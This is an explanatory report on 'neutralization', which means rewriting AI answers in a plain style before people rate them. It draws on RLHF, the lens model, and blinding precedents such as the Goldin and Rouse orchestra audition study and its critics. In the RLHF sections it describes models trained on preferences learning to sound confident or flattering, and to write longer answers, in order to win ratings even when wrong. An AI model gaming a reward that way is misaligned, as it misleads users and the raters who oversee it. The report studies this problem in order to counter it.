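# Blind auditions, anonymous applications and masked peer review as precedents for rewriting AI answers in a neutral style before people rate them

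## Surface cues, human raters and the rewriting of model answers

Neutralization is a proposed step in evaluating and training AI language models. Developers often ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, and those choices then shape the next version of the model. Proponents worry that a fluent, well-formatted, confident answer can win even when it is wrong. In neutralization, a person or a language model first rewrites both answers in one plain style, preserving the content as far as possible, and the reader compares only the rewrites.

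The idea has precedents outside AI. Many orchestras put a screen between candidate and jury so that jurors hear the playing without seeing the player. Some employers remove names and other personal details from job applications before anyone assesses them. Many journals use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the author is.

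All of these target surface cues. In this report, a surface cue is a feature that an evaluator can notice but that is not the quality being judged, such as a name, a face, formatting or a confident tone. Masking means hiding the identity of a work's maker from the people who judge it, and some fields call this "blind" or "anonymous" judging. A rater is a person who judges model answers, usually by preference comparison, which means choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt.

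### How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

The best-known method for training on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first turn a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, they adjust the question-answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

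The arithmetic of the middle step is short, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, set it out in its standard form. The reward model reads a question together with one answer and returns a single number, the score r. For two answers A and B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

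If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the rater will choose A. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. Training then adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score was 2 higher, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.13 if the rater chose B.

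This channel carries very little information. The data usually record only which answer won, not whether the rater had a good reason, a bad one or none. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the answer, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to a binary choice before training. He also points out that the winning answer only has to look better than the alternative. It may be wrong, and sometimes both are.

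In the last step, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using methods such as direct preference optimization. Both approaches train on the raters' choices, including any leaning the raters share.

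### Why the model picks up what sways the rater

Random mistakes by raters tend to cancel out across many comparisons, but a shared bias does not. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the more confident of two equally correct answers 70% of the time. The reward model fits those choices best by giving confidence a bonus of about 0.85 points. Suppose also that the questions are hard to check, so raters pick the right answer over an equally confident wrong one only 60% of the time. Correctness then gets a bonus of about 0.41 points. If the two bonuses add up, a confident wrong answer scores 0.44 points higher than a hesitant right one, and the reward model predicts that it will win 61% of comparisons between them.

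Training a model towards the score makes this worse, because the score rewards both correctness and a confident tone, and the tone is easier to produce. The model can answer correctly only if it has the knowledge or can work the problem out, but it can sound confident on every prompt. Training will therefore make it sound confident even on prompts it can't answer correctly.

Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization. The reward model's score keeps rising during training, while the quality of the answers, measured another way, peaks and then declines. His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. He considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score is at best correlated with what users want.

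A reward model's preferences can also differ from those of the people whose choices it stands in for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers one feature at a time and compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. It reports gaps of more than 50% between model and human preference rates for vague and jargon-filled answers, but only about 15% for structured ones. The reward models drew on several preference datasets, so the gaps cannot all come from one group of raters. The gaps suggest that improving the raters' judgements would not fully solve the problem.

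### Evidence that style moves raters

Length is the best-studied example. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the mannerisms of recent papers in language processing, reports that work from 2024 had found that preference training makes answers longer and that much of the measured gain from the training comes from length. Also in 2024, Sharma and colleagues reported that raters and reward models favour answers that match the user's views, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues added lists, bold text, links and emojis to the favoured features.

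In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people at a conference and online compared the assistants' answers in pairs. The site hid the models' names until after the vote, but the longer answer still won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the votes when the two were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

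That is a correlation, and a longer answer may win because it is better. Huang and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for complete and detailed answers. About a fifth of the lowest-rated assistant's answers were under 150 characters, which would disappoint most readers whatever style they prefer.

The second stage of the same study comes closer to showing the training loop. Each agent received the votes on its assistant and had three more days to improve it. Most of the agents used direct preference methods. The lowest-rated assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 508, and the assistant closed most of its gap to a reference model. But only five of the ten assistants wrote longer answers afterwards. One wrote much shorter answers and stayed near the top, and another gained 98 rating points with its length almost unchanged. The agents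 could also use other data, so the votes alone may not account for the lowest-rated assistant's longer answers.

Experiments that hold the message fixed and vary the wording give cleaner evidence. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between variants of the same text. They preferred the variant with more of the words that feedback training probably promotes, by 52.4% to 47.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a much larger effect when a model rewrote blunt human replies to acknowledge the other person's view without changing the verdict. The effect nearly disappeared when the original reply was model-written.

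Surface cues do not strongly influence ratings in every dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that, in one set of preference data, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own. How much raters rely on style probably depends on the kind of question and on how much they care about the answer, since raters with no real preference have little else to judge by. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters may have no real preference on routine content, and reports that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale.

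### Neutralization step by step

The procedure adds one stage to the ordinary preference comparison. One model answers a prompt twice, or two models answer it once each. A person or a language model is then instructed to rewrite both answers in the same plain style, with the same level of formality, similar length where the content allows it, and no headings, bold type, greetings or compliments. The rater sees the prompt and the two rewrites, but not the originals, and chooses between them.

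An invented example illustrates the purpose of rewriting answers. A prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and the correct answer is roughly 70 °C.

| | Original answer | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong) | Great question! Water boils at exactly **100 °C** on the summit. The boiling point is a **fundamental constant** of water, so altitude makes no difference whatsoever. | Water boils at 100 °C on the summit. The boiling point of water does not depend on altitude. |
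| Answer B (right) | probably around 70, i think? theres less air pressure up there | Water probably boils at about 70 °C on the summit, because the air pressure there is lower. |

A rater who does not know the physics might well choose the original A because it sounds like a textbook. In the right-hand column that advantage is mostly gone, and the rater has two plain claims with two reasons to weigh. Neutralization gives the rater no new knowledge, so it can help only if the rater has some ability to tell the better reason from the worse one once the polish is gone.

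Even in this small case, the rewriter must decide whether to keep the hedging in answer B ("probably" and "i think"). If the rewriter keeps it, as the table does, the answers still differ in confidence, which may count against the right answer. If the rewriter drops it, the rater judges a firmer claim than the model made.

Developers would also have to decide what to train the reward model on. They could attach the rater's choice to the original answers, so that the model trains on text in its natural style but learns from choices that style could not influence. Or they could train it on the rewrites, but then its training data would contain no bold headings or compliments, and its scores for such text would be hard to predict. The first option looks safer, though it only weakens the link between style and reward. The link will remain where the models that write better content also write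 in a more polished style.

Researchers have already tried parts of this with LLM judges, language models that take the place of human raters. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), judges still favoured their own answers after a model had rewritten the candidate answers in a common style, but less than before.

Style control is a statistical alternative that leaves the answers unchanged and adjusts the scores after people have voted. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes it as an answer to the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" Neutral rewriting instead tries to give the answers the same style before people rate them.

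### Cues outside the work and cues inside it

The comparison with auditions, applications and peer review is limited because a name or a face lies outside the work. An orchestra can put a player behind a screen without changing the music, and an editor can delete an author's name without changing the argument. For AI answers, the equivalent cue is a label that gives the source. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested such labels by presenting comments, some of them containing logical fallacies, as the work of a human, an AI or a combination. It reports that participants were significantly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones only in the control condition. Removing such a label leaves the content unchanged, and blind comparison sites already hide the models' names.

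Length, formatting and tone are part of the answer itself, so removing them means writing a new text, and someone has to check that it makes the same claims. Current models seem able to preserve coarse content. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite comments on personal disputes in a warmer style, the verdict on who was in the wrong stayed the same in 97.9% of cases.

Paraphrasing preserves finer content, such as degree of certainty, less well. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences and measured whether the degree of certainty stayed the same. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of paraphrases of scientific findings changed it, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase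 stated it as the explanation. Prompts designed to prevent these changes reduced them but did not eliminate them. Several of the five models were small and inexpensive, and a stronger rewriter might do better. Another language model measured the certainty, though it matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average single annotator did. A rewriter meant to remove unearned confidence may therefore add some.

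A further difficulty, which even a perfect rewriter would not solve, is that cues inside an answer can be evidence of its quality as well as distractions from it. A hedge may be accurate because the evidence is weak, and a numbered list may be the clearest way to give someone six steps in order. Lambert goes further and treats style as part of what makes an answer useful, since presentation affects how well people take in information. On that view, a rater who prefers the better-organized answer is often not making a mistake.

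*Style over Substance* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate style from content in a dataset of preferences between model-written descriptions of emotion. A predictor given only the lengths of the two descriptions and which models had written them scored 65.8, almost as high as a trained judge given the text (66.5). When the researchers forced a scoring component to ignore style, its performance fell to near chance. That could mean the preferences had little to do with content or, as the paper acknowledges, that the correction removed legitimate signals of quality that varied with style. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

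## When hiding a cue should improve a judgement: the theory

A rater who cannot check an answer has to infer its quality from what is on the page. Psychologists' standard description of this situation is the lens model, which helps to show when hiding a cue should improve the judgement.

### The lens model

The lens model grew out of research on visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe how the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, who held that people perceive objects through a "lens" of available information. In the model, an evaluator judges something they can't observe, called the criterion, such as tomorrow's weather or an applicant's future college grades. They infer it from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature or the applicant's school grades. A cue's validity is how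 closely it tracks the criterion, and its weight is how heavily the evaluator relies on it. Accuracy, or "achievement", is the correlation between judgements and the criterion over many cases.

In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists. Ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Because Hammond had the factors, the estimates and the test scores, he could also calculate how strongly each factor correlated with IQ and how strongly each clinician relied on it.

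In this model, a surface cue is a problem only when people give it more or less weight than its validity warrants. School grades, for example, are not the same as college performance, but an admissions officer would be foolish to ignore them.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that researchers use to split accuracy into parts:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

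Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion. Rs measures how consistently the evaluator applies their own weights. G is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the evaluator's, so it is high when the two sets of weights are similar. C reflects anything the sums miss, such as a cue that the researchers left out, and is usually small.

Masking can raise G while lowering Re. It lowers Re if the hidden cue carried information that the others lack, and it can never raise Re, because the best prediction from fewer cues cannot be more accurate than the best prediction from all of them. It can raise G if the evaluator gave that cue a badly wrong weight. If consistency stays the same, masking improves the judgement when the gain in G outweighs the loss in Re.

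Across 259 task settings from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.55 and a mean G of 0.81. G averaged 0.71 in settings with more than three cues and 0.88 in settings with fewer, which weakly suggests that people weight a short list of cues better than a long one. However, this compares different tasks, not the same task with a cue removed. It is also unclear whether masking would make evaluators more consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth found no relation between consistency and the number of cues, but *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier research in which consistency fell as the number of cues rose.

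### Which cues to hide

MacCoun (2020) applied the lens model to masking in *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society*, and summarized the argument in a 2021 essay for the newsletter of the Brunswik Society. He recommends masking a cue when evaluators give it too much weight or rely on it even though it has no real connection with the outcome. Masking may be unnecessary when evaluators already ignore a worthless cue or use a valid one appropriately.

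According to the lens model, hiding a valid cue that judges already weight correctly makes their judgements less accurate, unless the remaining cues carry the same information. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether defendants will reoffend before trial. Women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal history, age and substance use, so a risk score that leaves out gender overestimates the risk for women. If the score included gender, courts could detain fewer people without reducing public safety.

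When cues go together, an evaluator who loses one may also rely more on another. MacCoun's example is "ban the box", policies that stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. He cites a 2018 field experiment by Agan and Starr as evidence that employers then hired significantly fewer people from groups they associate with crime, apparently using race as a substitute for the missing information. Similarly, raters of rewritten answers without bold headings might rely more on length or technical vocabulary.

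A single cue can both distract and inform. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which proposes hiding the names of things such as drugs from language models that rank them, warns that some names encode facts. The ending "-mab" marks a drug as a monoclonal antibody, so hiding the name also hides how the drug works. Hedges in AI answers likewise both distract and inform.

MacCoun also separates two reasons for masking, validity and fairness. The aim is validity in data analysis, fairness in the job market, and both in peer review. Someone may reasonably want to hide a valid cue because using it would be unfair to the candidate. Masking can also be unfair, for instance when it removes an allowance that evaluators were making for disadvantaged applicants. The case for neutralizing AI answers is about validity, so it depends on whether raters then choose the right answer more often.

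### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one, and one is more polished. The rater's leaning is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the right answer over the wrong one. The content alone moves the rater 0.5 towards the right answer, and polish moves the rater 1 towards the more polished answer.

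Rewriting may not work perfectly. Let *k* be the share of the evidence about quality that survives rewriting, and *l* the share of the polish that does. Then:

- if the wrong answer is the polished one, log-odds = 0.5*k* − *l*
- if the right answer is the polished one, log-odds = 0.5*k* + *l*

The table gives the rater's chance of choosing the right answer in each case. The last column gives the break-even point. If the right answer is the polished one in more than this share of pairs, the rater would do better with the originals.

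| What the rater sees | *k* | *l* | Polish on wrong answer | Polish on right answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1 | 1 | 38% | 82% | |
| Perfect neutralization | 1 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| Leaking polish | 1 | 0.4 | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Lost evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 56% | 42% |
| Both faults | 0.5 | 0.4 | 46% | 66% | 35% |

When the wrong answer is the polished one, perfect neutralization raises the rater's accuracy from 38% to 62%. When the right answer is the polished one, it lowers accuracy from 82% to 62%. The overall effect therefore depends on how often polish accompanies the right answer. Call that share *q*. The rater does equally well with the originals and with perfect rewrites when

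0.8176*q* + 0.3775(1 − *q*) = 0.6225

which gives *q* ≈ 0.56. Perfect neutralization raises accuracy only if polish accompanies the right answer in fewer than about 56% of pairs.

At *q* = 50% polish is unrelated to correctness, and neutralization raises accuracy only from 60% to 62%. At *q* = 61% a weight of 1 happens to be the most accurate weight this rater could give to polish. Accuracy on the originals is then about 65%, and neutralization lowers it by two to three points. Between 56% and 61% the rater gives polish too much weight but still does better with it than without it. A case for hiding a cue therefore has to show that raters overweight it so much that they would do better ignoring it.

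Losing evidence in the rewrite does more damage than leaving in some polish. Lost evidence lowers the break-even point to 42%, while leftover polish raises it slightly, because near that point polish is a weak but real clue and a small weight on it is about right. Developers should therefore probably tolerate a rewrite that still sounds a little polished before one that drops a reason or a qualification. Lost evidence is a realistic worry, since Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing often changes how certain a claim sounds.

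Evidence lost in rewriting hurts the best raters most. Suppose an expert's reading of the content is worth 2 instead of 0.5. When the wrong answer is the polished one, the expert chooses correctly 73% of the time from the originals and 88% from perfect rewrites. If the rewriter loses half the evidence, the expert's accuracy falls back to 73%. Neutralization then doesn't help the expert even in the case it is meant to fix, and it makes the expert less accurate when the right answer is the polished one.

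The example also assumes that the two answers always differ in polish. If they are equally polished, neutralization has nothing to remove and can only lose evidence. The value of *q* also depends on the models that write the answers, and training on raters' choices can shift it. A developer who measured *q* on an early version of a model could not assume that it still held for a later one.

### The argument for blinding by default

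Editors and employers seldom know enough to decide cue by cue what to hide. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) defend a rule for scientific peer review that requires less knowledge. They call information task-irrelevant when it is not good evidence for answering the evaluator's question. Under their rule, "presumptive blinding", a journal hides task-irrelevant information unless hiding it proves to have a significant downside.

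Ballantyne and Celniker argue that such information cannot improve a judgement and may bias it. Good intentions are not enough to prevent this, partly because people often fail to recognize their own biases, so a journal should withhold the information rather than rely on reviewers to disregard it. Masking makes reviews more impartial, meaning that reviewers consider only what is relevant to the task. An impartial reviewer can still be wrong, and Ballantyne and Celniker claim only an indirect link between impartiality and accuracy. Over many reviews, masking removes one source of error and leaves the others in place.

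Ballantyne and Celniker consider a hard case for their own view. Suppose a reviewer knows that 95% of an author's past papers were good, and that their own judgements of papers are right less often than that. The reviewer would do better to trust the record than to read the paper blind. Ballantyne and Celniker accept this in principle but doubt that reviewers can ever know they are in that position. Topics, methods and co-authors change, and researchers may lower their standards after promotion. The public record also leaves out the papers that journals rejected. They conclude that a track record is not a reliable guide in practice and count it as task-irrelevant.

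This reply seems right about what a reviewer could justify, but the test in the lens model is whether relying on the cue makes judgements more accurate. A reviewer's unexamined trust in good authors might improve accuracy. Ballantyne and Celniker's evidence on this point comes from one society's conference, where reviewers who saw authors' names showed biases but predicted quality no better than reviewers who did not see them.

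They also answer the objection that reviewers in small fields will guess the author anyway. They reply that such guesses often fail, and that masking still helps whenever the reviewer has no idea who wrote the paper. That defence applies only partly to neutralization, because polish can survive rewriting by degrees, as *l* does in the example, whereas a reviewer usually either knows the author or does not.

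Ballantyne and Celniker's argument comes closest to neutralization when they discuss grant proposals to the Gates Foundation. A 2020 study by Kolev and colleagues traced a gender gap in funding to differences in how men and women used language, which hiding names would not remove. Ballantyne and Celniker suggest that journals could begin with a bare-bones report of the findings, so that wording has less influence on reviewers. This is essentially neutral rewriting, except that the bare-bones version would be used only for the first stage.

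Whether the presumption covers style in AI answers depends on what the rater has to decide. Ballantyne and Celniker stress that the same information can be irrelevant to one task and relevant to another. Bold headings are no evidence that a recommended dose is correct, but they affect how quickly a patient can find it. So the presumption supports neutralization when raters judge which answer is correct, and much less when they judge which is more useful. In a preference comparison, raters usually judge only which answer is better, which mixes correctness and usefulness.

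One solution is to collect judgements in stages. In tiered review, which Ballantyne and Celniker favour, reviewers judge a study's methods before they see its results. Raters could likewise choose the more accurate of two rewrites, and only then see the originals and judge the presentation. This would require two judgements per pair, but the reward model could learn accuracy and presentation separately.

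*Why Blinding?* (2016) describes masking as a division of labour in which people who hold different parts of the information together reach a goal without certain biases. When AI answers are rewritten in a neutral style, the rewriter sees the original style and the rater does not. This keeps the original style from swaying the rater, but any leaning in the rewriter, such as a tendency to make claims sound firmer, affects the text every rater reads.

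### What has to be measured

Someone has to measure how heavily raters weight polish, how often the polished answer is the right one, how much content a particular rewriter loses, and how much of the original style it leaves in. Neither the lens model nor the presumption in favour of blinding supplies these numbers.

Researchers can estimate the weight a judge gives a cue by changing only that cue and measuring how much the choice changes. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses this method to test language models as judges, and measures separately whether a model can identify a cue and whether the cue changes its decision. A model may name the source with the better record yet barely change its choice when the researchers swap the two records. If people are similar, asking raters whether formatting sways them will not show how much it does.

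The average weight raters give a cue may not be enough to predict whether hiding it will help. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, people differ substantially in how they weigh cues, even when they have considerable experience of the task. Rewriting answers in a neutral style could therefore help a rater who is easily impressed by polish and hinder one who already discounts it.

The share *q* is hardest to measure on questions that raters cannot easily check, which are the ones neutralization is meant for. When the correct answers are known, researchers can count how often the more polished answer is right. Otherwise they need experts or some slower way of finding the truth. An estimate from checkable questions may not carry over, because a model that writes well about easy material may write just as well about material it gets wrong.

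## Orchestra audition records before and after the screen

Orchestras offer an unusual chance to measure the effect of masking because some judged players in full view in certain rounds and behind a screen in others, and kept lists of who advanced. The surface cue researchers have studied most in these lists is the player's sex.

### How a screened audition works

The best-known claims about the screen come from *Orchestrating Impartiality*, by the economists Goldin and Rouse (2000), which also describes how large American orchestras hire. An orchestra advertises an opening, and applicants send a résumé and often a tape of required pieces. Live auditions usually have a preliminary round, a semifinal and a final. A committee of orchestra members can advance any number of players from the first two rounds. The music director joins for the final, and the winner gets a post for life after a short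 probation.

In a screened round, a heavy cloth that lets sound through or something like a large room divider hides the player from the committee. The personnel manager gives each candidate a number, and the jurors write their ratings next to that number. Only the manager can match numbers to names until the last screened round is over. Because footsteps can reveal a player's sex, some orchestras roll out a carpet to the middle of the stage. Where there is no carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the sound of footsteps himself.

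Many French orchestras take precautions beyond the screen, according to *À l’aveugle* (Ravet, Hatzipetrou-Andronikou and colleagues, 2025). They forbid anyone to speak to the candidate, give jurors and candidates separate toilets and routes through the building, and ban warming up on stage, since a few familiar notes could identify the player. Players also tell stories of jurors getting round the screen, in one case by using a mirrored ceiling. Candidates play short prescribed excerpts, which makes it hard, though perhaps not impossible, for a juror to recognise them.

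The screen rarely covers the whole process. In Goldin and Rouse's records, it hid the players in 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals, but only 17% of finals. The jury also sees the winner throughout the probation period. The screen therefore usually affects who reaches the final, but the jury can see the finalists when it chooses the winner.

Jurors may also hear less of a player behind a screen than of one they can see. Ravet and colleagues report that French juries in crowded first rounds may ring a bell to stop a player after barely a minute, and that jurors find this easier when they can't see the person. Orchestras may value the time this saves.

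The Boston Symphony Orchestra introduced a screen for preliminary rounds in 1952, and most other major American orchestras followed between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. The main aim was to stop conductors from favouring their own students. Women made up fewer than 10% of new hires before 1970. From the early 1980s they made up about 35% in Boston and Chicago and about 50% at the New York Philharmonic. But women were entering many professions in those years, so the timing alone does not show that the screen was responsible.

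### What Goldin and Rouse collected

Eight major orchestras gave Goldin and Rouse confidential lists of the people who had auditioned between the late 1950s and 1995, with notes on who advanced. After exclusions, the sample had 7,065 people and 14,121 person-rounds, where a person-round is one musician playing in one round. Goldin and Rouse worked out each musician's sex mostly from first names. They also compiled the rosters of 11 orchestras from concert programmes. The rosters list only the winners of auditions, and include 1,128 new members who joined between 1970 and 1996.

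Orchestras adopted the screen in different years and for different rounds. For each type of round, Goldin and Rouse estimated how much the screen changed a woman's chance of advancing and subtracted how much it changed a man's, because screened rounds may have been easier or harder for everyone.

### Women did relatively worse behind the screen

In the simplest comparison, the share of women who won the job was 2.2 percentage points lower than the share of men when every round was screened (standard error 1.2), and 0.6 points higher in the other auditions (standard error 1.0). Researchers usually rule out chance only when an estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. In every type of round, women also did worse relative to men with the screen than without it.

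The pattern remains after adjusting for the year, the instrument and other features of the audition. In preliminaries with no semifinal to follow, the screen was associated with a 6.2-percentage-point fall in women's chances of advancing relative to men's (standard error 2.8). In semifinals the fall was 14.2 points (standard error 6.6). These are among the paper's statistically stronger results, and they count against its conclusion.

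Goldin and Rouse's explanation is that the screen changed who applied. If women expected a fairer hearing, more of them would audition, including weaker players, so the average woman in a screened audition would be less accomplished than the average woman in an open one. Screened preliminaries averaged about 40 candidates, compared with 26 for unscreened ones. Women made up 36.7% of candidates in screened preliminaries without a semifinal and 32.7% in unscreened ones. But screened rounds tended to come later, when more women were auditioning anyway. Goldin and Rouse say in a footnote that they could not show empirically that the screen changed the pool of women.

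Later writers have sometimes missed that footnote. Fang and O'Flaherty, for example, whose study of Asian musicians is discussed below, write that Goldin and Rouse established that blind auditions increased the number of women who auditioned.

*First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) offers a theoretical model of how applicants might respond. An evaluator with a publicly known bias against women chooses between a blind audition and one that reveals the applicant's sex and ability. The applicant then decides whether to enter and how hard to prepare. Weaker women gain most from the blind audition when the bias is mild, and the most able women gain most when it is strong. An influx of weaker women therefore fits mild bias better than the open hostility that Goldin and Rouse document among conductors. But the model has only one applicant and two levels of ability, so it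 is at most a reason for doubt.

Another possible reading of the raw figures is that committees favoured women when they could see the players, and the screen stopped them. To tell the two readings apart, Goldin and Rouse had to hold the players' ability fixed.

### The same musicians with and without a screen

The lists include names, so Goldin and Rouse could follow musicians across auditions. They gave each musician a separate baseline in the statistical model, so the estimated effect of the screen comes only from people who played both with and without one. Only 6% of the musicians had done so in the same type of round.

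The table shows how often these women succeeded under each condition and the estimated effect of the screen on women relative to men. The estimates also adjust for the year and other features of the audition.

| Stage | Women who succeeded: screen / no screen | Effect for women relative to men, in points (standard error) | Person-rounds behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 28.6% / 19.3% | +11.1 (6.7) | 639 |
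| Preliminary, then semifinal | 20.0% / 13.3% | −2.5 (25.1) | 55 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% / 56.8% | −23.5 (13.3) | 223 |
| Final | 23.5% / 8.7% | +33.1 (18.1) | 67 |
| Hired overall | 2.7% / 1.7% | +0.6 (1.3) | 911 |

All five estimates are less than two standard errors from zero, but Goldin and Rouse call the effects in the first kind of preliminary round and the final round statistically significant. Their table gives p-values of 0.063 and 0.042 for these rounds, although these come from tests of whether the screen changed a woman's chances at all, not whether it changed them more than a man's.

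The paper's most famous claim is that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent. That figure almost certainly comes from the first row, where women advanced in 28.6% of person-rounds behind a screen (32 of 112) and 19.3% in the open (18 of 93), a ratio of 1.48. If the performances were independent, the gap of 9.3 points would have a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +21 points. In relative terms, that is anything from a fall of about a tenth to an increase of nearly 150%. This is only a rough guide, because the same women appear in both groups and the performances are therefore not fully independent.

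The paper also claims that the screen increased a woman's chance of winning a final "by severalfold". In the same-musician comparison, women succeeded in 4 of 17 attempts with a screen and 2 of 23 without one. Men succeeded in none of 12 attempts with a screen and 2 of 15 without one. One or two different decisions would have changed the result substantially.

In semifinals, by contrast, women did much worse with a screen than without one. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees wanted women in the final and could favour them only when they could see who was playing. That is possible, but the records contain no evidence of the committees' motives. The suggestion also weakens the rest of their argument, because the screen would then have checked bias against women in some rounds and bias in their favour in others.

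The effect of the screen is also hard to separate from the effect of the orchestra. Goldin and Rouse note that the unscreened preliminaries in the same-musician comparison came from only one orchestra, so that orchestra's general attitude to women would look like an effect of the missing screen. They therefore pooled all the rounds from three orchestras that had changed their policy and looked at musicians who had auditioned for the same orchestra before and after the change. In this comparison, the screen helped women by 4.1 points relative to men, with a standard error of 3.9. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the paper, and its estimate is much smaller than the famous ones.

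### From rounds to jobs

The effect on hiring matters most, but it is the hardest to estimate because fewer than 3% of those who audition win the job. The estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3, so the screen could have more than doubled a woman's chances or cut them sharply. Goldin and Rouse say they would need more data to find a statistically significant effect.

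Goldin and Rouse also estimate that the screen explains about a third of the growth in women's share of new hires. They assume 30 candidates per audition and one hire. Before the screen, women were 20% of candidates and about 10% of hires, so each of the 6 women had a 1.7% chance of being hired. With the screen, women were 30% of candidates and 35% of hires, so each of the 9 women had a 3.9% chance. This rise of 2.2 points accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in women's share of hires, and the larger number of women auditioning accounts for the rest. Goldin and Rouse attribute 1 of the 2.2 points to the screen, which is roughly half of the rise and so about a third of the growth.

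The 1 point is rounded from an estimate of 1.1 (standard error 1.3) in the analysis without year effects. Using the table's 0.6 instead lowers the screen's share to about 18%. Given the uncertainty, the screen could have caused all of the growth or slowed it.

Goldin and Rouse also used orchestra rosters to compare new members before and after each orchestra adopted the screen, allowing each orchestra its own trend over time. Women's share of hires was 7.5 percentage points higher with a screen; the average share was about 30%. The estimate is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it is not statistically significant either. The rosters cannot show whether the orchestras chose differently or had different applicants to choose from.

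### The criticism of 2019

People who repeated these findings often left out the qualifications. As early as 2001, The Daily Princetonian's *Study shows that blind auditions may benefit female musicians* reported the 50 percent rise as applying to preliminary rounds in general. Harvard Kennedy School's summary page, *Orchestrating Impartiality*, states that blind auditions "significantly reduced gender-biased hiring".

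Two critics re-examined the tables in 2019. Pallesen, in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, pointed out that the raw figures favour men in auditions behind the screen, and that the samples in the same-musician comparison are too small to support any conclusion. He noted that only the p-value for finals, 0.042, was below the usual threshold of 0.05. Since the table reports at least eight tests, he applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, and got about 0.33.

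Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, criticized Goldin and Rouse's study in May 2019, as Reason's *Junk science* recounts. He concluded that "the data are too noisy to form any strong conclusions", according to a passage reproduced by Hot Air (2019), a conservative blog. He also objected to Goldin and Rouse's remark that nearly all their estimates were "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter. Small, noisy samples can produce large estimates by chance, so size alone is not evidence of an effect. Christina Hoff Sommers brought the criticism to a wider audience in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, which The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias* reported.

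Goldin replied in a column by the science columnist Faye Flam, *Blind auditions help women succeed* (The Japan Times, 2019). She said that the 50 percent figure came from musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and that it applied only to certain stages, as the paper states. She saw these musicians as a kind of natural experiment, because a screen might attract different applicants. Flam thought it was fair of Gelman to complain that he could not tell how the figure was calculated, but she added that noisy data do not prove that the screen had no effect or that orchestras did not discriminate.

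The critics are right that the data cannot support the headline numbers. Pallesen goes too far when he says that the raw table shows the exact opposite of what the paper claims because, as he acknowledges, the applicants may have differed between blind and open auditions. Goldin and Rouse therefore compared the same musicians across both kinds of audition. This answers the objection about the raw figures but not the one about noise, since limiting the comparison to people who played both ways is what makes the samples so small. The estimates suggest that the screen may have helped women in some rounds by an unknown amount, and they provide very little evidence about hiring.

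### French orchestras and the sex of the instrument

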